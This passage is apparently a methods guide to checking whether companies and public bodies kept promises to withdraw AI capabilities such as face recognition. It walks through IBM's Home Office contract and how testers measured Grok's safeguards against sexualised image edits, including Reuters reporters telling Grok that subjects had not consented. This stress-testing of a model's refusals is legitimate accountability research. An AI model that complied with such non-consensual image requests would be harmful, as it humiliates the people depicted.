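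Dropping a promise is different from breaking it, and a company that deletes a pledge has not necessarily taken up the work it had ruled out. A contract for AI weapons would have contradicted the 2018 list if it had been signed in 2024, but the same contract signed in March 2025 would not contradict the principles. Each entry on the checker's list therefore needs the dates between which the promise applied.

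### Another country

When a company writes an announcement for one country, it often doesn't say whether the withdrawal applies anywhere else. If the capability continues abroad, the evidence is usually there too, in product pages in other languages, city council papers, filings with privacy regulators and the local press. A checker who searches only in English, or only in their own country, will miss much of it.

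Availability often differs between countries for innocent reasons. Meta brought its celebrity-scam protection to Britain and the European Union about five months after it began testing elsewhere, and said it had talked to regulators first. South Korea initially got only the account-recovery feature, and Meta did not announce the scam protection there until September 2025. Some moves are purely technical. When Microsoft retired the emotion functions, it also told customers with Face API resources in its North Central US data-centre region to move them to another region. That would change where the service ran, but would not by itself restore a retired function or bring it to a new market.

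Axon, the leading maker of police body cameras, is a clearer case. In 2019, the American company said that police use of face recognition raised serious ethical concerns, and its AI ethics board led it to keep the technology off its cameras. The Daily Herald's *AI-powered police body cameras, once taboo* describes that step as temporary. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon cameras that checked for the faces of about 7,000 people on a "high risk" watch list.

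The Edmonton police announced the test themselves. Biometric Update's *Edmonton police first to test facial recognition body cams from Axon* summarises their release, in which they said they wanted to assess the technology's feasibility and functionality, with up to 50 officers wearing the cameras during December. Rick Smith, Axon's chief executive, called the pilot early-stage field research and denied it was a product launch. Because the police and Axon both discussed the test openly, it is best seen as a small reversal of a decision that Axon had not presented as permanent. But someone who read the 2019 decision and then checked only American police forces would have found no sign of the test.

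A pilot with an end date is worth checking again after that date. Citizen Lab's *Edmonton Police Trial AI Facial Recognition Bodycams* (2026), published in late April, still described the trial in the present tense, nearly four months after it was due to finish. The wording may be loose, or the police may have extended the trial. They could settle the question by publishing an end date. The answer matters because Kate Robertson, a researcher at Citizen Lab, which studies digital surveillance at the University of Toronto, said the trial was probably the "most high risk algorithmic surveillance program" she had seen in Canada.

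### A partner, a reseller or a neighbouring agency

Axon's test involved a partner as well as another country. According to UNB, a Bangladeshi news agency, the cameras used a face-recognition model from a third party that Axon declined to name. A company that has said it will not build something can buy it from someone else. A company can also stop selling a capability and license it to another firm, which sells it under a different brand.

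Because two organisations are involved, the evidence often comes from the partner, which made no promise. The partner may advertise the arrangement or name its supplier in the software's licence notices. But an old logo on a reseller's website proves little, and a function that a product could perform may be switched off. Motorola Solutions, Axon's competitor, says it can enable face recognition on its cameras but has chosen, for now, not to use it for proactive identification. Finding the function in a Motorola specification would only confirm what the company has already disclosed.

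Public bodies use this route too, but the people who made the promise often aren't the ones who use the software. For example, a city council passes a limit, and the police, who may have opposed it, have to work within it.

San Francisco banned its police and other city departments from using face recognition in 2019. Biometric Update, summarising a Washington Post investigation, reported that the city's police had still made at least five requests for searches to a regional intelligence centre and the police in neighbouring Daly City. None produced a match. Police in Austin, Texas, which also has a ban, made 13 requests to a neighbouring department. Chesa Boudin, San Francisco's former district attorney, said police were using the technology without saying so.

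San Francisco's lawmakers had foreseen this. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *San Francisco Bans Facial Recognition Technology Amidst Wave of Government Scrutiny* (2019), the ordinance forbids departments to obtain, keep, access or use the technology or "any information obtained from" it. The ban on information would have covered any name Daly City sent back. Because the five searches found nobody, a lawyer might argue that the police obtained no information, but asking another agency to run the software looks very much like using it.

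This is relocation if supervisors knew about the requests and allowed them, because the searches had then moved to a place where the public would not see them. If individual officers sent the requests against instructions, the department failed to enforce the ban. Five known requests look more like the work of a few officers than a department's usual practice, but the number alone cannot settle the matter. A neighbouring force can also innocently run a search for its own case and later share the suspect's name. To distinguish that from a search run at the department's request, the checker needs to know which agency opened the case and who asked for the search.

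New Orleans police received face recognition alerts through a route that the wording of the law did not cover. A 2022 ordinance limited police use of face recognition to specific violent crimes and required trained examiners at a state facility to oversee it. But as The Marshall Project (2025) pointed out, those rules were written on the assumption that the police would do the searching. Residents and businesses had put up about 200 cameras with face recognition on private property, which sent video to a nonprofit called Project NOLA. When the system spotted someone on a wanted list, it sent an alert to officers who had installed the group's app.

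The practice began in early 2023, and neither the police nor Project NOLA clearly explained it to the public. According to Newser, the nonprofit had no formal contract with the city, so a search of city contracts would not have revealed it. Axios' *New Orleans may be first U.S. city* (2025) reported that it was probably the first live AI surveillance system of its kind in a major American city. The police paused the alerts in April 2025, about two months after the Washington Post began asking for records about them. Anne Kirkpatrick, the police superintendent, credited one of her captains with drawing attention to the problem.

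New Orleans comes closest of these cases to relocation. The police had one channel with rules and examiners and, for about two years, another that ran through an app on officers' phones. The fit is imperfect because the ordinance dealt with searches for suspects in particular crimes, while the cameras watched everyone who walked past. The police also did not run the searches behind the alerts, but they decided whether officers could act on them, so the setting was within their control.

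*Project Dystopia* (Agaro, 2025) reports that in July 2025 the council was considering an ordinance to authorise continued use of the live system. Passing it would give the police open permission from then on, but it would not change what the public had been told during the previous two years.

### The same function under a new name or with a new input

Public criticism often focuses on a particular term. If people object to "facial analysis", a company can satisfy them by renaming the function, or by making the same judgement from a voice or a written answer instead of a face. A checker can avoid being misled by describing the capability by its effect on people, who may be identified, ranked, refused or watched, and then looking for anything else the organisation sells that has the same effect. Archived product pages are the best evidence, since a new name usually appears in the marketing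 at about the time the old one disappears.

HireVue, an American company, sells software that scores recorded job interviews. The software once used applicants' facial expressions as well as their words. In late 2019, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group in Washington, complained about HireVue to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency. EPIC (2021) said HireVue's tools, which the company claimed could measure traits such as "cognitive ability" and "emotional intelligence", were unproven, invasive and prone to bias.

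HireVue announced in January 2021 that it had dropped facial analysis. It had stopped using it in March 2020, according to SHRM's *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening*. The company said its language analysis had improved so much that the visual part "no longer significantly added value". HireVue continued to score interviews, now based on what applicants said, and was open about that.

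HireVue's change of input was a real withdrawal for applicants who feared that software would mark them down for an unusual face or a disability that affects expression. It changed very little for those who objected to being scored by an opaque algorithm at all. EPIC's complaint raised both objections, and HireVue's decision addressed only the first. Since HireVue named the part it was removing, its promise was narrow, and it appears to have kept it. By its own account, however, that part had stopped being useful, so removing it is weak evidence of what the company would do if the stakes were higher.

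HireVue said it had removed visual analysis from "all of its new assessments", which leaves open what happened to the assessments employers were already using, so a checker would list those. SHRM's account does not limit the removal to new assessments. The announcement came with the results of an outside audit, in which the auditors concluded that the assessments "work as advertised" on fairness and bias. A checker would also note that the auditors had examined only one use, hiring people early in their careers, so their conclusion may not hold for other assessments.

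Before the withdrawal, EPIC had already accused HireVue of deceptively claiming that it did not use facial recognition. Facial recognition and facial analysis are separate functions, as they are in Amazon's Rekognition, so a company could honestly say that it analysed faces without recognising anyone. When HireVue announced the withdrawal, EPIC called the halted function "facial recognition" in its headline and "facial analysis" in the text below. Someone who searched for only one of these terms could miss some of the evidence, so the list should include every name the function has had.

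### A blank checklist

The list should start with the settings that have the most use or revenue. Orrin earned three times as much from casinos and shops as from its phone app, so a checker with only one afternoon should spend it on the casinos. The checker should also look for pairs of settings, since a capability can move along two routes at once, as it did when Axon's cameras reached Edmonton with another firm's model inside.

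The checker fills in these lines first:

- Organisation, and date of the announcement:
- Where the dated copy is saved:
- The capability, described by what happens to the person affected:
- Other names the organisation has used for it:
- Dates between which the promise applies, including any notice period:
- Who made the promise, and who uses the system, if they are different:
- Date of this list:

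Each setting gets its own row in the table, so a large company will need several rows for some routes. "Stated", "implied" and "absent" mean the same as in the reading of the announcement. "Nothing found" in the last column is a result and should have a date like any other.

| Route | Setting, by name | Does the announcement cover it? (stated, implied, absent) | Has the organisation disclosed it? When, and with what explanation? | Trace to look for | Innocent use to rule out | Date checked and result |
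|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which other products could do this? | | | | | | |
| Can other firms' software still call it? | | | | | | |
| Which customers does the announcement leave out? | | | | | | |
| In which other countries could it run? | | | | | | |
| Which partners, resellers or other agencies could supply it? | | | | | | |
| What else does the same thing under another name or from another input? | | | | | | |
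| Could the organisation's own staff still use it? | | | | | | |
| Which two routes could work together? | | | | | | |

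## Searching contracts and government records

Public bodies usually have to publish what they buy. A police force that wants face matching advertises the contract, names the winner and accounts for the money, whatever the supplier has promised the public. The buyer made no such promise and has little reason to protect the supplier's reputation, so its records are often the best evidence of what a supplier sells when there is no public app to test.

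| Record | What it can reveal | What it usually leaves out | How soon it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tender notice | What the buyer wants, in what stages, and an estimated price | The supplier and the detailed specification | Months or years before the work starts |
| Award notice | The supplier, price, dates and number of bids | Subcontractors, technical terms, and whether the system is running | Weeks after the award: 9 to 53 days in four Home Office examples |
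| Government inventory of AI use | The agency, the product and a stated purpose | Which of the product's functions the agency uses | At the next update, sometimes with no reliable date |
| Freedom-of-information answer | How often staff use a system, and their emails and policies | Anything exempt, such as commercial secrets | About a month in Britain if the body answers on time, much longer after a refusal |
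| Budget paper | Why a project exists, who will use it and its total cost | Often the supplier and the product | When the project seeks approval or its costs change |
| Court filing | Internal documents and witnesses' accounts | Whatever the parties settle, seal or don't need to argue about | Months or years after the events, and only if somebody sues |

Freedom-of-information requests are the best of these for measuring use. Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* cites Telegraph figures, based on such requests, showing that British police ran more than a quarter of a million face searches on stored images in 2024, about one every two minutes. No contract notice would give that total, though it doesn't show whose software ran the searches.

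Budget papers are better for finding out what a system is meant to do. In Britain, a department's most senior official has to justify the spending on a large project in an "accounting officer assessment". UKAuthority drew on one to report that the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, wanted a new biometric matching platform for uses including visa, asylum and passport applications, bail, police vetting and the identification of victims.

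Inventories and court filings require more caution. The US Justice Department's inventory disclosed the FBI's Project Tyr but did not make clear which Rekognition functions the project used. Charles Forrest's tribunal case put allegations about British police on record but did not test them.

### Finding the right notice

A search of the British register for "IBM" and "facial recognition" could miss the biggest IBM contract in this field, because the award notice does not contain the phrase "facial recognition". The Home Office called the project a "Biometrics Matcher Platform" and wrote of "facial matching" and a "face algorithm". A checker should therefore try several terms for the function, then search by buyer, and then by the supplier's registered name, which here is IBM United Kingdom Limited.

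A checker who finds one notice can usually find the others. *Biometric Matcher Platform and associated Services* (Home Office, 2021), an early request for suppliers' views, has the reference C21640, which the department also used for the tender, the award and a later correction. Britain's other register, Contracts Finder, lists the same contract under a different reference, so the checker has to search there by title. The Contracts Finder entry (Home Office, 2023) gives an end date that is missing from the main award notice and lists the agreement itself as an attachment.

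### IBM's letter to Congress

On 8 June 2020, two days before Amazon announced its pause, IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, wrote to five members of Congress about racial justice. The blog post *IBM takes a stand on race and bias* reproduces the letter. Krishna wrote, "IBM no longer offers general purpose IBM facial recognition or analysis software." He added that IBM opposed the use of any technology, including other vendors' face recognition, for mass surveillance, racial profiling or violations of basic human rights.

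Many readers took this as a complete exit. Meyer (2020) wrote in Fortune's *IBM pulls out of facial recognition, fearing racial profiling and mass surveillance* that IBM had "pulled out of the facial recognition game". European Digital Rights (EDRi), a coalition of 44 organisations, told Krishna in an open letter, *Re* (2020), that it had read the statement "with great interest and hope". But ASIS's *IBM Discontinues Facial Recognition Business to Advance Racial Equality* relayed an Axios report that IBM would keep supporting its existing face recognition customers, an early sign that the exit was partial.

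That September, IBM asked the US Commerce Department to restrict exports of "one-to-many" matching, which searches a whole database for a face, unlike the one-to-one check that unlocks a phone. CIOReviewIndia's *IBM Calls For Limiting Export Of Facial Recognition Software* (2020) quoted IBM as calling one-to-many matching the type "most likely to be used for mass surveillance", racial profiling or other abuses. IBM was concerned about "certain foreign governments", according to Focus Malaysia's *IBM*.

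Krishna's post disappeared from IBM's website in early 2022, judging by the web archives that TechSpot consulted. The Home Office was preparing its tender at the time, but companies often remove old pages, and there is no evidence that the two were connected. IBM also stood by the commitment when journalists asked about it in 2023.

### What the Home Office bought

The Home Office first asked suppliers for their views on the platform on 31 August 2021. The tender followed on 1 April 2022. In that notice, the Home Office's *Biometrics Matcher Platform and associated Services* (2022), the department estimated the price at £49.8 million and divided the work into five stages:

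- Stage 1: the new supplier takes over the existing platform, on which police compare marks from crime scenes with stored fingerprints.
- Stage 2: the other police fingerprint searches move to the platform.
- Stage 3: immigration fingerprints and photographs move across, and the platform gets a face algorithm. The notice describes this as "an enabler for Strategic Facial Matching for Law Enforcement".
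- Stage 4: the collections of the passport office, the settlement scheme for EU citizens and a newer immigration programme join them.
- Stage 5: "Facial matching for law enforcement use-case."

Any company that bid therefore knew it was bidding to help police match faces. Outsiders could have learned this that day, almost sixteen months before the award notice, but not that IBM would be the supplier. They also couldn't see the details, because bidders had to sign a non-disclosure agreement to read the project documents and needed staff with security clearance for the more sensitive ones.

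IBM and the Home Office signed the contract on 28 June 2023, after the department received two bids. On 21 July, the Home Office (2023) published the award, with the same five stages and a price of £65.66 million before tax. Four days later, the Home Office (2023) issued a correction because that figure included value-added tax, and the price without it was £54.72 million. Anyone who relied on the first notice would have overstated the pre-tax price by a fifth. According to the Contracts Finder entry, the lower price covers the contract's maximum term of eight years, an average of about £6.8 million a year.

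### IBM's reply and its critics

The contract became controversial when Liberty Investigates, a British investigative newsroom, and The Verge compared it with the 2020 letter. Wilding's *IBM promised to back off facial recognition* reports the response of IBM spokesman Imtiaz Mufti, who said that IBM no longer offered general-purpose face recognition, that the Home Office platform was "not used in mass surveillance", and that it could not take in video, which is typically needed to pick a face out of a crowd. The platform was meant to help police and immigration services identify suspects from stored fingerprints and photographs.

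Wilding pointed out that matching a photograph against a database is the one-to-many matching IBM had warned about in September 2020. Matt Mahmoudi, a technology researcher at Amnesty International, said no use of one-to-many face recognition is compatible with human rights law, so IBM should stop selling it. Kojo Kyerewaa of Black Lives Matter UK accused IBM of stepping over "the body and memory of George Floyd" for a contract.

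IBM is right that a platform without video input cannot scan a street as people walk past, but police can still use one to identify people one at a time by running searches on still images. The Home Office's *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Idemia facial recognition algorithm* (2025) explains that police typically take the images for these searches from security cameras, phones, dashcams, doorbells and social media. For example, an officer can take a still from a recording of a demonstration and search for one of the faces in it.

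The September statement is weaker evidence against IBM than it first appears. IBM said which kind of matching was most likely to be abused, and a company can believe that and still sell the technology to a government it trusts. But the statement makes it hard for IBM to treat the Home Office work as a different, harmless kind of face recognition. If Mahmoudi's argument is right, IBM should turn down the contract even if it never promised anything.

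### The words that decide the dispute

Whether IBM broke its promise depends mostly on what "general purpose" means. Biometric Update's *IBM facial recognition contract provokes debate on specifics, and ‘general purpose’ fear* reports that an IBM policy paper also uses the phrase without defining it, and adds that defining it now might look like changing the terms after the fact.

The phrase could describe how IBM sells the software. A general-purpose product would then be one that any customer can buy ready-made, and the promise would not cover a platform built for a single ministry. IBM's introduction to the letter supports this reading, since it refers to face recognition "products" that the company had discontinued. But governments often commission large systems to their own specifications, so this reading would have left IBM free to build a face-matching system for any police force that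 ordered its own, even though the letter was largely about policing.

The phrase could instead describe what the software does. A system that handles visas, passports, asylum claims and criminal suspects is about as general as face matching can be. On this reading, IBM broke its word when it took on the work.

The second "IBM" in Krishna's sentence also matters, because it limits the promise to the company's own face recognition. The Home Office has often bought the platform and the matching software separately. In one tender, the Home Office (2017) sought only face-matching software, and a year later the Home Office (2018) described the platform and the algorithms that plug into it as "two distinct parts". If another company's algorithm compares the faces, IBM can say it offers no IBM face recognition, even while its platform runs the searches.

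Mufti doesn't seem to have made this argument. The version of the promise he gave journalists left out the second "IBM", which made it broader than the original.

The sentence about other vendors closes part of that gap, but it rules out only abuses such as mass surveillance. Most people take mass surveillance to mean watching large numbers of people who aren't suspected of anything. A search for one suspect after a burglary doesn't fit that description, so IBM has the stronger argument on this point as long as police search only photographs of people they have arrested.

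Stage 4 could change that, because it puts the passport and immigration collections on the same platform. It isn't clear from the notices whether police could search them. If they could, millions of people who have never been arrested would become candidates in every search, and IBM's denial would be very hard to defend. The rules on who may search which collection matter more to this case than anything in the exchange between IBM and its critics. The first place to look for these rules is the copy of the agreement on Contracts Finder, and the next step is a freedom-of-information request.

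On the present evidence, IBM made a narrow promise that the public took as a broad one. Krishna's sentence was limited from the start, and the buyer published the contract under IBM's name. Still, IBM saw that many people had misread the letter and did not correct them. It also never defined the promise's main term, so it cannot show that it kept the promise.

### The contract by 2026

The first term of IBM's contract runs until 27 June 2028, but the police part of the project is late. In a 2024 notice, the Home Office described Strategic Facial Matching, the project named in stage 3, as a new national service for law enforcement, with a basic version due that spring. Two years later it was still not in use. In a written answer on 25 March 2026, a Home Office minister told Parliament that police would test the system "in the coming months" and that the government had committed £26 million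 to it (Jones, 2026, *Police*).

The face algorithm comes from Idemia, a competitor of IBM in biometrics. The Home Office announced in December 2025 that it had chosen Idemia's software through a competition that included tests of the bidders' algorithms. The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested the algorithm on 3,513 searches of a database of about 180,000 images, and the right person came first every time (*Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm*, 2025). Most of the test photographs were of good quality, so searches on blurred camera footage may go less well. The laboratory's description of the service also settles one factual point in the dispute. Police will submit a still image of an unknown person and compare it with a reference database, which is one-to-many matching.

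Neither the minister nor the laboratory mentioned IBM. A briefing by POST, the British Parliament's science office, lists NEC, Cognitec and Idemia, but not IBM, among the main suppliers of face recognition to British police. The evidence that IBM's platform will run the police searches therefore comes from the wording of the 2022 and 2023 notices, in which the Home Office included police face matching in the contract and named the same project. That is fairly strong evidence of the plan, but the department could since have moved the police service to another platform. No published record shows that police have searched for a face through IBM's system.

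A member of Parliament could probably settle this by asking which platform the new service runs on and who operates it. Jones answered the question about Idemia in fifteen days.

### What these searches miss

Private buyers don't publish tenders. If the invented company Orrin sells to casinos, no public register will list the sale, and the checker has to rely on marketing material, customers' privacy notices or a lawsuit. Intelligence agencies and some military buyers also keep contracts secret. For customers like these, finding no contract is only weak evidence that they haven't bought the capability. For an ordinary ministry that has to publish its larger contracts, several years without a relevant entry is reasonable evidence that it hasn't bought the capability directly.

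A government body may still have bought face-recognition software indirectly. A notice normally names the main contractor, which can then buy software from other companies, and the IBM award notice doesn't mention Idemia. UKAuthority reported that the Home Office had agreed a contract in 2019 with Leidos, an American contractor, to bring together its police fingerprint and immigration systems. A checker who searched only for the software's makers could miss an arrangement like this. It helps to search for the large contractors too, then look for their suppliers in press releases, job advertisements and test reports.

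The hardest entries to interpret name a product but not what it does. In May 2024, the Home Office (2024) disclosed a £6 million support contract for IBM software that "continues to be used" in its biometric systems. The department mentioned business processing, development tools and security functions, but did not make clear whether any of the software handled faces. Stotles' *IBM Enterprise Licensing Agreement*, a commercial tracking site's copy of a similar notice, is no more specific about £4.9 million of IBM licences. In November 2025, the Home Office (2025) reported paying £3.6 million for IBM "matching software" but did not specify whether it matches faces, fingerprints, names in two databases or something else.

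The department awarded IBM the 2024 and 2025 contracts without open competition, so it published no call for bids that might have described the work. A checker who finds such an entry should look up the product in IBM's technical documentation, then ask the buyer which functions it has switched on. Until the buyer answers, the checker should mark the entry as unresolved on the checklist, because the word "biometric" beside a company's name is not evidence that the company is matching faces.

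## Testing the product in every setting where it is offered

Contracts and inventories show what organisations buy, but they rarely show what a chatbot will do for somebody who downloads it. Anyone can test that by making the same requests in each setting and recording how often the system delivers the capability. Other people can repeat the test, and the result doesn't depend on a spokesperson's wording. Results go out of date quickly because a company can change its software overnight, so the tester needs to record the date and time of every request.

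One successful request is weaker evidence than it seems that a capability is still available. If a system's safeguards fail on 2 per cent of requests, someone who tries 60 times has a 70 per cent chance of at least one success, and could then truthfully report that the capability "still works", as could someone testing a system that complied every time. To tell the two systems apart, the tester needs to measure the success rate on a set of requests planned before seeing any results.

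### How to design the test

Suppose Orrin, the invented face-matching company, says it has ended face matching. A tester recruits 60 volunteers and sends one photograph of each, with the same wording, to both Orrin's app and a partner's website that runs on Orrin's software. The tester sends both requests for each volunteer on the same day, each in a new session so that earlier messages can't affect the answer.

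The product identifies 5 of the 60 volunteers in both settings, 30 only on the partner's site, 3 only in the app, and 22 in neither. That makes 35 on the partner's site and 8 in the app. Because the requests were matched, the tester can set aside the 27 volunteers whose results were the same in both settings and look only at the 33 whose results differed. If the two settings were equally permissive, those 33 would divide roughly evenly, and a split at least as lopsided as 30 to 3 would occur about once in 700,000 tests.

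Testers need to choose their accounts as carefully as their requests, because a limit may apply only to free users, new accounts or some paying users. MediaNama, an Indian publication on technology policy, found that X restricted Grok's image editing inconsistently across paid accounts, according to Particle News' *New Tests Find Musk’s Grok Still Generates Non‑Consensual Sexualized Images*. A tester with one paid account could therefore have honestly reported either that image editing was restricted or that it was not. Common Sense Media's *Grok and @grok on X* describes broader testing by the American nonprofit, which covered the mobile app, the website and the account on X, in several modes, with test accounts for ages 13 to 17.

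If a company blocks a capability by country, people in those countries need to run the test. A tester elsewhere who disguises their connection as local may get a result that no local user would get, because the company might also check the billing address or the phone's app store.

For a capability that can humiliate people, the photographs should show adults who have agreed in writing to what kinds of image the test may produce, who will see the images and when the tester will delete them. Testers should never use pictures of children. They also need legal advice first, because consent does not make every image lawful to create. Testers may still have to leave some settings untested. According to Ars Technica's *Musk claims Grok made “literally zero” naked child sex images*, the Paris nonprofit AI Forensics confirmed that X had blocked some of Grok's outputs in Britain, but the nonprofit's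 spokesperson thought testing the "edit" button on X would be unethical. Reporters at the technology site The Verge had avoided part of that problem by using selfies.

Testers can check that the editor is working in each setting by making a harmless request, such as changing the colour of a jacket. Without this check, an outage or a used-up daily allowance could be mistaken for a refusal. Testers can also send the same sensitive requests to rival products to see what ordinary safeguards can achieve. If every rival refuses, the company cannot easily argue that the problem is too hard to solve.

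Before the first request, the tester fixes the number of requests, the date of the last one and the rules for judging the answers, and leaves a dated copy with somebody else. Five outcomes cover most image tests:

- The system delivers what the tester asked for.
- It delivers a milder version.
- It refuses and gives a reason.
- It returns an error or no answer.
- It returns a picture of somebody else.

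Two people should judge each picture separately, without knowing which setting it came from. Testers should include only plain requests in the main count and count attempts to get round a refusal separately, because a company that leaves a capability open to anyone who asks has a different problem from one whose users have to trick the system. Image generators give different results for identical requests, so testers should make each request several times. Repeating the same tests some weeks later can detect limits that the company was still rolling out during the first round.

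### How the Grok limits arrived

In January 2026, xAI both made Grok and owned X, so it controlled every place where people used the chatbot directly. On X, the public Grok account replied to users' posts, and users could also work privately in a Grok tab or press an edit button on an image. Outside X, Grok had a standalone app and a website, Grok.com. According to AI Forensics, xAI had added a "Spicy Mode" to the website in August 2025, which let users make adult content, including full nudity. Through the autumn and December, more and more people asked the public account to undress women in photographs.

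The surge began on 31 December, when Elon Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini and one of a rocket with a woman's undressed body superimposed on it. In the New York Times investigation *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images posted by the Grok account between that day and 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before.

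X's first limit restricted the account's image generation to paying subscribers. Conger and colleagues date it to 8 January, while Bloomberg Law and AI Forensics date it to the 9th. In *Elon Musk's X limits some sexual deepfakes after backlash*, Collier, Goggin and colleagues (2026) report noticing the account's new replies early on Friday the 9th, so the change probably came overnight and fell on different dates in different time zones.

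Collier and colleagues at NBC News tested the other settings the same day, using photographs of a clothed person who had agreed to it. The public account seemed to have largely stopped making sexualised images of identifiable people. The app and the Grok tab on X still put people into swimwear and underwear, and neither required a paid account. The Verge got similar results with free accounts on the website, in the app and in the tab, including one full "nudify". It also found that the edit button on X's desktop site would still undress people. *X's half-assed attempt to paywall Grok doesn't block free image editing* notes that pictures made with the button stayed out of the public feed. X declined to comment on whether it was working to close these gaps.

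X's announcement of 14 January, as quoted by the German broadcaster DW, set two limits that differed in scope. The ban on editing photographs covered only "the Grok account". X had also blocked users from generating images of real people in bikinis or underwear, both through the account and "in Grok in X", but only where such images were illegal.

| Setting | Does the statement rule out editing photographs of real people? | Does it rule out generating such images? |
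|---|---|---|
| Grok account on X | Yes, everywhere | Only where illegal |
| Grok tab inside X | Not mentioned | Only where illegal |
| Standalone app | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Grok.com | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The edit button on X is hard to place in this table because X may not have considered it part of "Grok in X". X also did not list the countries where the block applied, so a tester could not know what result to expect in, say, Spain.

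The limits were not fully visible at once. The Washington Times (2026) wrote on 15 January that several reports contradicted the claim that people could no longer use Grok on X to undress others. Companies often introduce limits in stages, so those early failures alone would be weak evidence against X.

### Estimating how many images appeared on X

Everything the Grok account posted was public, so researchers could estimate its output by sampling its posts, without making any requests themselves. Three groups did this, and each used software to judge the pictures.

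Conger and colleagues ran two AI models over 525,000 images that the account posted from 1 to 7 January. One model identified images containing women, and the other judged whether an image was sexual. The reporters then checked a selection by hand. They concluded that at least 41 per cent of the account's posts, or 1.8 million, probably contained sexualised images of women, and called the estimate conservative.

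The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaigning research group that Musk had sued in 2023, took a random sample of 20,000 images that Grok made from 29 December to 8 January. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, the group classed 12,995 of them (65 per cent) as sexualised, including 101 that probably showed children. Scaled up to all 4.6 million images Grok made in that period, these counts give about 3 million sexualised images, including more than 23,000 of children.

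With a random sample of that size, chance adds very little error to the larger figure, about 30,000 images either way. The estimate for children is based on only 101 pictures, so its range is proportionally wider, from roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Mistakes by the software would add to the error in both estimates.

Most of the gap between 41 and 65 per cent probably comes from definitions. The CCDH counted men and children as well as women, and included anyone in underwear or swimwear, in a sexual position, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. That would include a woman who asked for a picture of herself in a swimsuit on a beach. Many of the pictures showed people whom Grok had undressed against their will, but neither figure is a count of those pictures alone.

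*Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), published by AI Forensics, was the earliest of the three. Bouchaud collected 20,000 images that Grok made for about 8,500 users between 25 December and 1 January, without selecting them by content. Google's Gemini model classified 53 per cent of them as showing a person in minimal attire, such as underwear or a bikini. Bouchaud checked 100 images by hand and got similar proportions, although a check of that size can easily be off by ten percentage points.

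New safeguards may not explain the whole drop to under 10 per cent by mid-January, because the people making requests had also changed. Verified users accounted for 22 per cent of the images before the limit to subscribers and nearly all of them afterwards. If paying users had always asked for different things, the share would have changed even if the software had not. A product test avoids this problem because the tester sends the same requests before and after. Still, the drop is large and agrees with what NBC's reporters saw in the account's replies, so X had very likely placed real restrictions on the account.

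### Why 2,000 conversations are not a rate

On 19 January, AI Forensics analysed a separate collection of 2,000 user conversations with Grok. Euronews' *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (2026) reported that an "overwhelming" majority depicted nudity or sexual activity. The contrast with the figure of under 10 per cent on X appears to measure how much worse the other settings were.

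AI Forensics did not explain how it chose the conversations, so its findings can't be treated as rates for all Grok conversations. Outsiders see only those that reach a public page, for example because a user pressed "share", and people don't share at random. Suppose a website hosts a million conversations, of which 1 per cent, or 10,000, are sexual. If 1,800 of those become public, along with only 200 of the other 990,000, then 90 per cent of the public conversations will be sexual. The collection could also understate abuse if users keep their most abusive pictures private. And conversations in which Grok refused may never be shared, so the collection can't show how often it refused.

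The 2,000 conversations prove that Grok had made such material, and AI Forensics could pass specific images from them, including some of people who might be minors, to the French authorities. The group's own tests are better evidence for comparing settings. Paul Bouchaud told WIRED that the team could still produce photorealistic nudity on Grok.com "in ways that Grok on X cannot". WIRED's *Elon Musk’s Grok ‘Undressing’ Problem Isn’t Fixed* also reports that the magazine used free accounts on the website, in Britain and the United States, to remove the clothing from two pictures of men. In the British version of the app, Grok asked for a year of birth and then made the image.

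Two pictures of men are little evidence of how Grok treated women. Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* (2026) reflects the same doubt in its title. Testing equal numbers of pictures of men and women, and counting the results separately, would settle the question.

### The Reuters test

Nine Reuters reporters, six men and three women in Britain and the United States, ran the most informative test. They uploaded photographs of themselves and one another, fully clothed, and asked Grok to put the people in sexually provocative or humiliating poses. They did not ask for full nudity or explicit sex acts, which American law might cover. Reuters published *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) on 3 February, and the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* gives the results in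 detail.

The people in the photographs had consented, but the reporters told Grok that they were friends, colleagues or strangers who had not. Sometimes they added that the person was shy or had survived abuse. This design was clever because a system can't tell from an ordinary photograph whether the subject consented. Its maker might have pleaded ignorance if the reporters hadn't told Grok there was no consent.

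| Dates | Requests | Met by Grok | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14–16 January | 55 | 45 | 82% |
| 27–28 January | 43 | 29 | 67% |

In 31 of the 45 successful requests in the first round, the reporters had warned Grok that the subject was particularly vulnerable. In 17, they had said they would use the picture to degrade the person. Warnings therefore often failed to stop Grok, but we can't tell whether they made any difference, because Reuters did not report how many warned requests Grok turned down.

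The reporters sent identical or nearly identical requests to OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama. All three declined every time, usually with a warning about consent.

Grok did not fulfill 24 requests over the two rounds, but it called only seven of them inappropriate. In other cases it gave no answer, showed a generic error or made pictures of different people who looked AI-generated. Safeguards may have silently caused some of these failures, and faults may have caused others. If a quarter of the failures were faults, Grok's willingness to comply was higher than the table suggests.

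Reuters contrasted "the Grok chatbot" with the public account on X, but did not give separate counts for the app, the website and the tab inside X, so the results show that Grok remained permissive in private use but not which private setting was worst. Reuters judged the public account by what it was posting, and did not report testing it with a matched set of requests.

### Did Grok improve between the two rounds?

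A fall from 82 to 67 per cent looks like progress. To judge whether it was, a reader has to know how far each figure might be from the rate Grok would have shown over thousands of similar requests. For a share *p* of *n* requests, a standard formula called the Wilson interval gives the range of true rates that fit the result:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

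At 95 per cent confidence (*z* = 1.96), the first round gives a range of about 70 to 90 per cent and the second about 53 to 80. The ranges overlap, but the underlying rates could still differ, so the difference needs its own calculation.

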